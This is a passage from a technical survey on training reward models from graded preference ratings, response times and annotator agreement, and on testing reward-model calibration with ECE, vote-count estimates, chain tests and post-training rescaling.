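*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on role-playing chatbots, calculated the margin from the probability that the reward model's own language model assigned to each response. The paper reports a 13% improvement over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but the method also collected extra training data. A more probable response isn't necessarily a much better one, so this margin measures the model's confidence more than how strongly people prefer one response to another.

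Another option, which HelpSteer2 uses, is to multiply the loss by the rating, so that "much better" counts as three labels and "slightly better" as one. If 70% of people strongly prefer A and 30% slightly prefer B, the learned gap rises from 0.85 to log(2.1 / 0.3) = 1.95. If nobody prefers B, the gap still grows without limit, and the weights only change how fast it grows.

### Giving each rating a fixed probability

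Developers can also convert each rating into a probability z and train the reward model to predict it:

loss = −z · log P(A preferred) − (1 − z) · log P(B preferred)

The probability z plays the same role as a vote share, so four ratings with probabilities of 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% have target gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. A single label is then enough to keep the gap from growing without limit. However, no gap can settle above 2.94, even if one response is catastrophic.

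Liu and colleagues propose choosing the probability that each rating stands for before labelling starts, and explaining these probabilities to annotators. The instructions might say that rating response A "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. Individual annotators can be wrong, but the method requires their ratings to average out to the true share of people who prefer A.

If graded ratings have the same average as simple votes, each rating is less noisy than a vote. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A simple vote, scored 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of 0.16. If annotators can call a tie, scored 0.5, they could reach the same average of 0.8 with 60% choosing A and 40% calling a tie. The variance would then be 0.06, so it would take nearly three simple votes to estimate the average as precisely as one of these labels.

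Liu and colleagues tested the idea with labels simulated from a reward model of 27 billion parameters. They trained a model based on Llama 3.2 1B and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Possible labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% |
| A, tie or B | 80.2% |
| Five levels | 81.0% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. Accuracy on data like the training data hardly changed. The simulated annotators satisfied the averaging assumption exactly, which real annotators are unlikely to do.

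The proposed instructions would also change what the labels measure, from how much the difference between responses matters to how many people the annotator expects to agree. Under them, an annotator who thinks a spelling mistake hardly matters, but expects 99% of people to prefer the response without it, should give that response the strongest rating.

### Learning what the ratings mean

An ordinal model estimates the meaning of each rating from the data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, divide the possible gaps into intervals, one for each rating, and learn the cut-offs between them along with the reward model. The probabilities come from a standard statistical model called the ordered logit:

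P(rating k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(cut-off k − gap)))

The chance of one particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. For example, suppose annotators can't call a tie and the cut-offs on A's side are 0, 1 and 3:

| True gap | B better | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 39.9% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 2.2 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 45.8% | 31.0% |
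| 4 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 22.2% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 95.3% |

If the team ignores the strength ratings, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. With the ratings, the team can easily tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 6, because the share of "much better" ratings rises from 73% to 95%. If the cut-offs are known, one rating gives at least 11 times as much information about the gap as a choice alone when the gap is 4, and at least 18 times as much when it is 6.

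The top category still has no upper limit. If every annotator says "much better", the reward gap can grow indefinitely, as it can when every annotator says "A". Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if a reward model puts every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and cut-offs by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so they penalise large cut-offs. Noisy ratings make a perfect fit less likely, but a large network can memorise them, and the penalty then helps to set the reward scale.

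Afsharrad and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have ratings from −3 to 3. Their best version used the same cut-offs, with opposite signs, for both directions of preference. Its accuracy averaged 71.1% across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models, compared with 69.4% for the loss multiplied by the rating, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for fixed probabilities. It was the most accurate method in 7 of the 12 combinations. A version that learned separate cut-offs for each direction averaged only 67.6%.

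Predicting preference strength is a better test for this purpose. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the best version predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models with the older methods and fitted cut-offs afterwards, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Learning the reward model and cut-offs together clearly helped, although the model still usually got the exact rating wrong.

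Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average learned gap on wrongly ordered RewardBench pairs fell from 3.83 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.50 with theirs. They take this to mean that the remaining errors were on ambiguous pairs. Some of the drop may come from a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on the cut-offs tends to shrink the rewards too. Dividing these gaps by each model's typical gap would give a fairer comparison.

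### Response times and agreement

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and software can record response times without asking them anything. But response times may vary more with reading speed than with the strength of the preference. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator on texts of similar length. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't depend on the exact relationship between time and strength.

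The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this order. If two comparisons have learned gaps g₁ and g₂ in favour of the chosen responses, and the first was faster, the probability of the observed order is

e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

If the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the probability is 49%. If the gaps are swapped, it is 22%, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can also use labels that have no recorded time.

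In simulations, *ResponseRank* matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. It did not work with the response times in MultiPref, perhaps because those times included the extra work of rating preference strength and explaining choices. Sorting by annotators' stated preference strength, which had only two levels, improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 points, well within chance variation.

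Agreement among MultiPref's four annotators was a better signal. Sorting pairs by agreement raised RewardBench 2 accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires several votes on each pair, so a team that normally buys one vote per pair would spend more on labelling, even with fewer pairs. As with any vote share, annotators can also be unanimous about a trivial difference.

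*ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation to test whether a model has learned how strong preferences are. It takes random pairs of items, calculates the absolute difference between their true scores and between their learned scores, and finds the correlation between the two sets of differences. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 6. Learned scores of 0, 4 and 12 give a correlation of 1, because they differ from the true scores only in scale. Learned scores of 0, 2 and 4, which compress the gap between the second and third responses, give 0.87 over the three possible pairs.

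The measure therefore depends on the shape of the scores but not on their scale or direction. A model that ranked everything backwards could score 1, so researchers need to report accuracy alongside the measure. Calculating it exactly requires true scores, which are normally available only in simulations.

### When annotators use the signals differently

One annotator may call any real improvement "much better", while another saves that rating for responses that avoid a dangerous error. If annotators receive pairs at random, this mostly adds noise. If the first annotator labels all the cooking questions and the second all the medical ones, the reward model learns to penalize recipe mistakes more heavily than dosage mistakes.

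| Method | What it does about different rating habits | What happens if nobody chooses the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | Nothing, since everyone has the same margins | The gap keeps growing |
| Loss multiplied by the rating | Nothing, since everyone has the same weights | The gap keeps growing |
| Fixed probabilities | Relies on shared instructions and on errors averaging out | The gap settles, unless the rating has a probability of 100% |
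| Learned cut-offs | Adjusts for habits that all annotators share | The gap settles if the ratings vary |
| *ResponseRank* | Compares each annotator's answers only with one another, if grouped by annotator | The gaps keep growing, but in an order that follows the signal |

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of a rating habit shared by all annotators by shifting ratings by one level. Even when they shifted every rating, RewardBench accuracy stayed close to its original value because the cut-offs moved too. Their model uses the same cut-offs for all annotators, so it can't correct for one person who rates unusually generously. The model could be extended with separate cut-offs for each annotator, but estimating them would require enough ratings from each person and some pairs that several people had rated.

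Grouping by annotator and text length removes two major influences on response time, but not the difficulty of the judgement. Finding the error in one of two long proofs takes time, even if everyone who finds it strongly prefers the other proof. *ResponseRank* would treat this slow choice as a weak preference. A careless click is fast, so it looks like a strong preference. Response time is therefore least reliable where a team has encouraged annotators to hurry.

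### Which record to collect

A team that only wants to pick the best of several responses can manage with records of which response annotators preferred. If it also needs to measure accurately how much better one response is than another, the easiest improvement is to keep information it already collects. Many labelling forms ask for preference strength, and storing each rating with the annotator's identity and response time takes almost no extra effort. The team can then fit an ordinal model later, even if it trains only on choices today.

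If the budget allows only one judgement per pair, the team should ask for a rating with several levels and a tie option, particularly on clear pairs. A rating takes a little longer than a choice, but in the ordinal example it was worth at least 11 choices at a gap of 4. So far, the best-supported way to use the ratings is with learned cut-offs that are the same in both directions. Having every annotator rate the same small set of pairs would show whether they need individual cut-offs.

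Teams that already buy several votes per pair can also use agreement to estimate preference strength, but they shouldn't buy extra votes on clear pairs just for that. Response times are worth trying only if annotators do nothing except read and choose. The team should first check, on pairs with strength ratings, that each annotator's faster choices go with stronger preferences.

Where some mistakes could cause serious harm, experts' time is better spent labeling the severity of errors in single responses than labeling pairs. Ten responses to a prompt need only ten severity labels, and those labels apply to all 45 possible pairs. Developers still have to choose how many points worse a severe error should score than a minor one, based on how much risk they are willing to let the policy take.

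## Checking calibration from near ties to clear differences

A reward model is well calibrated if people choose each response about as often as the model predicts. If it predicts that 90% of people will prefer one response to another, about 90% should. A team can check this with new votes, but the test needs enough pairs in which one response is clearly better to reveal errors in large reward differences.

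### Running the test

The test pairs should come from the responses that the reward model will score in use. If developers plan to train a policy with it, they can take prompts like those they expect from users, have the policy write several responses to each, and pair the responses at random. Pairs left over from active learning are a poor substitute, because a selection rule picked them and an older policy may have written them. The team then takes four steps:

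1. Score every response and sort the pairs into groups by learned gap, for example 0–0.5, 0.5–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and above 5.
2. Add pairs to any group that is too small to test, and note how common each group was in the original sample.
3. Collect several independent votes for each group from people who can't see the scores, showing the two responses in random order and taking the same care with every group.
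4. For each group, plot the share of votes that went to the higher-scored response against the average share that the model predicted.

Sorting pairs by their votes instead of the learned gap would bias the test. Some unanimous pairs are near ties on which the annotators happened to agree, so the model would look underconfident on them even if its predictions were right.

For a fixed number of votes, the estimate of a group's average is most precise when every vote is on a different pair. Some pairs should still get several votes each, because an average can hide opposite errors. Suppose the model predicts for every pair in a group that 75% of people will prefer the first response, but the actual share is 55% for half the pairs and 95% for the rest. The average prediction is then correct even though each prediction is off by 20 points.

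Datasets that always list the preferred response first can also distort calibration measurements. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) explains that if a team uses the predicted probability of the preferred response, every prediction above 50% counts as right by definition. A well-calibrated prediction of 90% then looks like a 10-point error. The paper corrects this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. Putting the higher-scored response first, as in step 4, gives the same calibration error if the groups are symmetrical around 50%. Entering pairs twice doesn't double the evidence, so confidence intervals should still use the original number of votes.

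*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) includes a plot of this kind. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so the plot doesn't show how well calibrated the models would be on responses from a policy trained against them.

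### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. It is the average difference between predicted and observed shares, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (group's share of test pairs) × |observed share − predicted share|

The result depends on the mix of test pairs. Suppose a reward model's predictions are off by 2 points on borderline pairs and by 15 points on clear ones. If 90% of the test pairs are borderline,

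ECE = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 points

and if half are borderline,

ECE = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.5 points

The reward model is the same in both cases. A team that tested it on an actively chosen pool could report the lower figure and miss the fault. Weighting the pairs can restore the intended mix, but only if the test contains some clear pairs. Even with the right mix, a rare group barely affects the average, so the team should also report each group's error.

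ECE is also insensitive to errors in large gaps. If a reward model shrinks a gap of 6 to 4, its prediction changes from 99.75% to 98.2%, an error of only 1.5 points, yet such compression can lead a policy to take bad risks. Using ten equal-width probability groups, as is common, makes this worse because every gap above 2.2 falls in the same group. To help with this, one can convert each observed share p into a gap, log(p / (1 − p)), and compare it with the learned gap.

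A low ECE doesn't prove that a reward model is useful. If the data includes both orders of each pair, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. In an experiment in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, adding noise to the training labels lowered the calibration error because the predictions moved towards 50%. Measuring accuracy or log loss on the same pairs would reveal such a model.

Small groups, by contrast, make a good model look worse. If 75% of people prefer the higher-scored response and a group has 100 votes, a correct prediction of 75% will differ from the observed share by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

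Active-learning studies can measure calibration as well as the number of labels needed, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) do in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. On continuous-control tasks, their method for tracking a reward model's uncertainty matched or beat the alternatives on both measures.

### How many votes each group needs

For a 95% confidence interval of a given half-width, the number of independent votes is approximately

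p(1 − p) × (1.96 / error)²

Measuring a 90% share to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 votes, and measuring a 99% share to within 1 point takes about 380. The table's last column gives the number of votes needed to measure the gap itself to within 0.5.

| True gap | Share preferring the better response | Votes for ±5 points | Votes for ±1 point | Votes for ±0.5 in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
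| 0.41 | 60% | 369 | 9,220 | 64 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 138 | 3,460 | 171 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 15 | 380 | 1,550 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 4 | 95 | 6,200 |

A large gap takes few votes to check to within a set number of percentage points, but many to check to within a set number of units of gap. An interval of 99% plus or minus 1 point runs from 98% to 100%, which corresponds to any gap above 3.9. The formula is also only approximate when dissenting votes are this rare. If 4 of 380 people choose the lower-scored response, a more exact interval for the gap runs from about 3.6 to 5.8.

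Careless test votes can also make an accurate reward model look overconfident. At a true gap of 6, a lapse rate of 2% would reduce the gap estimated from the votes to about 4.4. Clear pairs have few dissenting votes, so the team can ask each dissenter to look again. Rechecking only the dissenters introduces little bias, because nearly all the careless votes that agreed would also have agreed if cast carefully.

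### Whether neighbouring gaps add up

A reward model gives each response a single score, so the score gap between responses A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The gaps implied by people's votes may not add up this way, and a chain test can show whether they do.

One check uses four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, with a learned gap of about 0.4 between neighbours. People vote on A against B, B against C, C against D, and A against D. The check converts each share of votes into a gap and compares the sum of the three small gaps with the direct gap between A and D. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to D, about 77% should prefer A to D.

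One prompt won't supply enough votes, so the team has to pool chains with similar learned gaps from many prompts. With 1,000 votes on each of the four comparisons, the difference between the sum and the direct gap has a standard error of about 0.13, so a mismatch above 0.26 is unlikely to be due to chance. Every comparison needs individual votes made with the same care, because extra care on the close pairs can create a mismatch by itself.

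If the gaps implied by the votes add up, an error in the learned gap from A to D comes from the reward model or its training data. If they don't, no set of scores can match all the votes, and the team has to decide which comparisons matter most.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on people's rankings of films and political parties. The method with the best calibration on pairs trained a separate classifier for each pair of items and adjusted its probabilities with a fitted logistic curve, a technique called Platt scaling. Its calibration became poor when the researchers converted those probabilities into a single score for each item. This could be because no single set of scores fits people's preferences, or because of random errors in the separate classifiers.

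Chains can also reduce the number of votes needed to measure a large gap. Measuring a gap of 6 to within 0.5 takes about 6,200 direct votes, while three steps of 2 take about 1,300 votes in total. This works only if gaps add up over that range. A team could first check that they do at a gap of 4, where a direct measurement of the same precision takes about 870 votes. In simulations, researchers know the true scores, so they can use the Pearson distance correlation to check the shape without a chain.

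### Benchmark answers and shares of people

Some published calibration figures compare a model's confidence with how often it picks a benchmark's correct answer, and others compare its predictions with the share of people who prefer each response. Suppose 70% of people prefer the correct answer in every pair of a test. A reward model that gives the correct answer a 70% chance of being preferred each time matches people perfectly. It also picks the correct answer every time, so it would be 30 points underconfident when measured against the benchmark's answers.

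Thies and colleagues tested reward models against benchmark answers. They took the Bradley–Terry models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, apart from two whose training made their scores unsuitable. Each prompt in the five categories they used has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The researchers turned the four scores into probabilities that each response is the best:

P(response i is best) = e^(r(i)) / (e^(r(1)) + e^(r(2)) + e^(r(3)) + e^(r(4)))

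The researchers sorted the probabilities into ten equal-width groups and compared the probabilities in each group with how often the response was the correct one. The formula for these probabilities in their appendix leaves out the exponentials. If the calculation did too, adding a constant to all four scores would change the results.

Models with lower calibration error tended to rank higher on the leaderboard, but the match was imperfect, and calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and least in those for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

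Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2* how they decided which answers were correct. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. The researchers used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, and they combined majority voting with manual checks for mathematics. To test for staying on topic, they generated off-topic responses. None of these methods measures what share of people would prefer the correct answer.

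Thies and colleagues left out one category that comes closer to testing the gaps between scores. Each of its 102 prompts has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the spread among correct answers smaller than the margin between correct and incorrect ones. Doubling all the scores doesn't affect the result, so the category tests the relative sizes of the gaps and not the scale of the scores. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 81.2 in this category, while an AI judge that came third overall scored 90.6.

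Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, also used benchmark answers. They trained reward models on 186,000 examples from real chatbot conversations, with an AI model inferring from users' next messages how satisfied they were. To test calibration, they took pairs from the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench and converted the gap in each pair into a confidence:

confidence = logistic(a × gap + b)

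They fitted a and b on half the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. The 2.76% therefore applies to the gaps after adjustment with a and b, not to the raw scores.

The constant b also causes a problem when the repaired gaps are used as preferences. If 70% of people prefer A to B, then 30% prefer B to A, and the formula can satisfy this for every pair only if b is zero. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy on those was 87%, compared with 77–78% on all pairs. The model was thus more likely to have the order right when the gap was larger, but accuracy doesn't measure how many people would agree or how much better the response was.

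Pairwise tests can't show whether scores are comparable between prompts either. Peng and colleagues checked this separately on 948 responses. They compared responses across all prompts and measured how often one that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't. Their models did much better than the Bradley–Terry models they tested. However, the training labels and the test labels both came from the same kind of AI-inferred feedback.

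Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the share of people who prefer each response as the target. They train several reward models and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the models that score A higher have a share of the total weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, models with 70% of the weight should score the short one higher.

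This is stricter than ECE because it checks each pair instead of a group's average. Halpern and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the two shares, and they prove that having few votes per pair adds a constant to it. With n votes on a pair, the constant is

p(1 − p) / n

averaged over the pairs. If 60% of people prefer A and the dataset has four votes, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.06, equivalent to a typical miss of 24 points. The constant is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. A team can also estimate it, as v(1 − v) / (n − 1) where v is the observed share of votes, and subtract it.

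Halpern and colleagues found that, on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model could reach. Three of the datasets had votes from people, and the fourth had preferences from AI models. But the researchers counted only which response each model scored higher, so a single model effectively predicted 100% for that response. On a pair that splits 70–30, its squared error is at least 0.09, whereas a Bradley–Terry model that predicted 70% would have no error. The result supports using several models to preserve opposed preferences, but it doesn't show that one model can't predict vote shares. It also doesn't help with large gaps, because a unanimous set of models predicts 100% whether the better response is slightly or far better.

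### What each pattern of errors suggests

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| True gaps are the same multiple of learned gaps in every group | Wrong reward scale | One multiplier |
| Overconfident on near ties, accurate on clear pairs | Majority labels or discarded votes on close pairs | Retrain on every individual vote |
| Accurate on near ties, underconfident on clear pairs | Hurried training labels on clear pairs | Label a sample of clear pairs more carefully |
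| Accurate on near ties, overconfident on clear pairs | Poor extrapolation from close pairs, near-unanimous AI labels, or careless test votes | Recheck the dissenting test votes, then label more clear pairs |
| Accurate on older responses, wrong on the current policy's | Missing coverage | Label the current policy's responses |
| Accurate on average, with opposite errors for different topics or lengths | Bias in the labels, or a feature the model handles badly | Label pairs that differ mainly in that feature |
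| Votes on neighbours don't add up to the direct votes | Choices that don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Repeat some pairs to separate carelessness from firm disagreement |

Several causes can produce the same pattern, so the table suggests where to look but can't confirm a cause. A reward model may also have more than one fault. For example, a scale that is too large can cancel the effect of hurried labels on clear pairs, so that the miscalibration is visible only on near ties.

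### Repairs after training

If every gap is wrong by the same factor, the team can correct them by multiplying all the scores by one number. It should choose the number that gives the lowest log loss on half of the fresh votes and check the result on the other half. Rescaling keeps the responses in the same order, and the gap between A and C still equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The correction matters for predicting vote shares or adding several reward models together, but usually not for policy training.

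*Judging with Confidence* reports a test of this repair on two AI judges, with Gemini's vote shares as the target. A single multiplier reduced ECE from 12.9 to 8.3 points for a judge based on Gemma 2 9B, and from 21.0 to 15.3 for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Much of the error remained, so scale was not the only problem. Retraining the Gemma judge with reinforcement learning gave a slightly higher ECE of 8.8 points but a lower squared error on individual pairs (0.076 compared with 0.084), so choosing by ECE alone would have favored the less accurate predictions.

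A single multiplier can also make correct gaps wrong. Suppose majority labels have stretched a borderline gap from 0.41 to 0.77, while a clear gap of 2.20 is correct. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the best multiplier is about 0.89. It leaves the borderline prediction at 67% instead of the true 60%, and lowers the clear one from a correct 90% to 88%.

A curve can correct each size of gap separately. The team fits a curve that converts learned gaps into probabilities and never gives a larger gap a smaller predicted share. This would fix both predictions in the example. But suppose A, B, C and D are each 0.77 apart, so the learned gap from A to D is 2.31. If the curve turns 0.77 into 0.41 and leaves gaps above 2 unchanged, the three steps add up to 1.23 while the gap from A to D stays at 2.31. No set of scores can produce these gaps, so the curve is suitable for predicting votes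 but not for training a policy that needs one reward per response. Among repairs that act only on gaps, only a single multiplier always keeps them additive.

The team could apply a curve to the scores themselves. Each response would still have one score, so the gaps would remain additive. The curve changes gaps according to where they lie on the scale, so it can stretch the differences among bad responses and shrink those among good ones. It can't fix a calibration error that depends only on the size of the gap.

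None of these repairs can make up for gaps in the preference data. If a reward model gives an odd response the same high score as a good one, no multiplier or curve will separate them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, annotators picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained little about how best to answer a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy at any sign of distress.

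The Anthropic researchers also found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. They repeatedly had people compare responses from the latest policy, added those comparisons to the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Since RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons of responses from several versions of the policy at once. Each round needs new test votes, because the old ones cover responses the policy may no longer produce.
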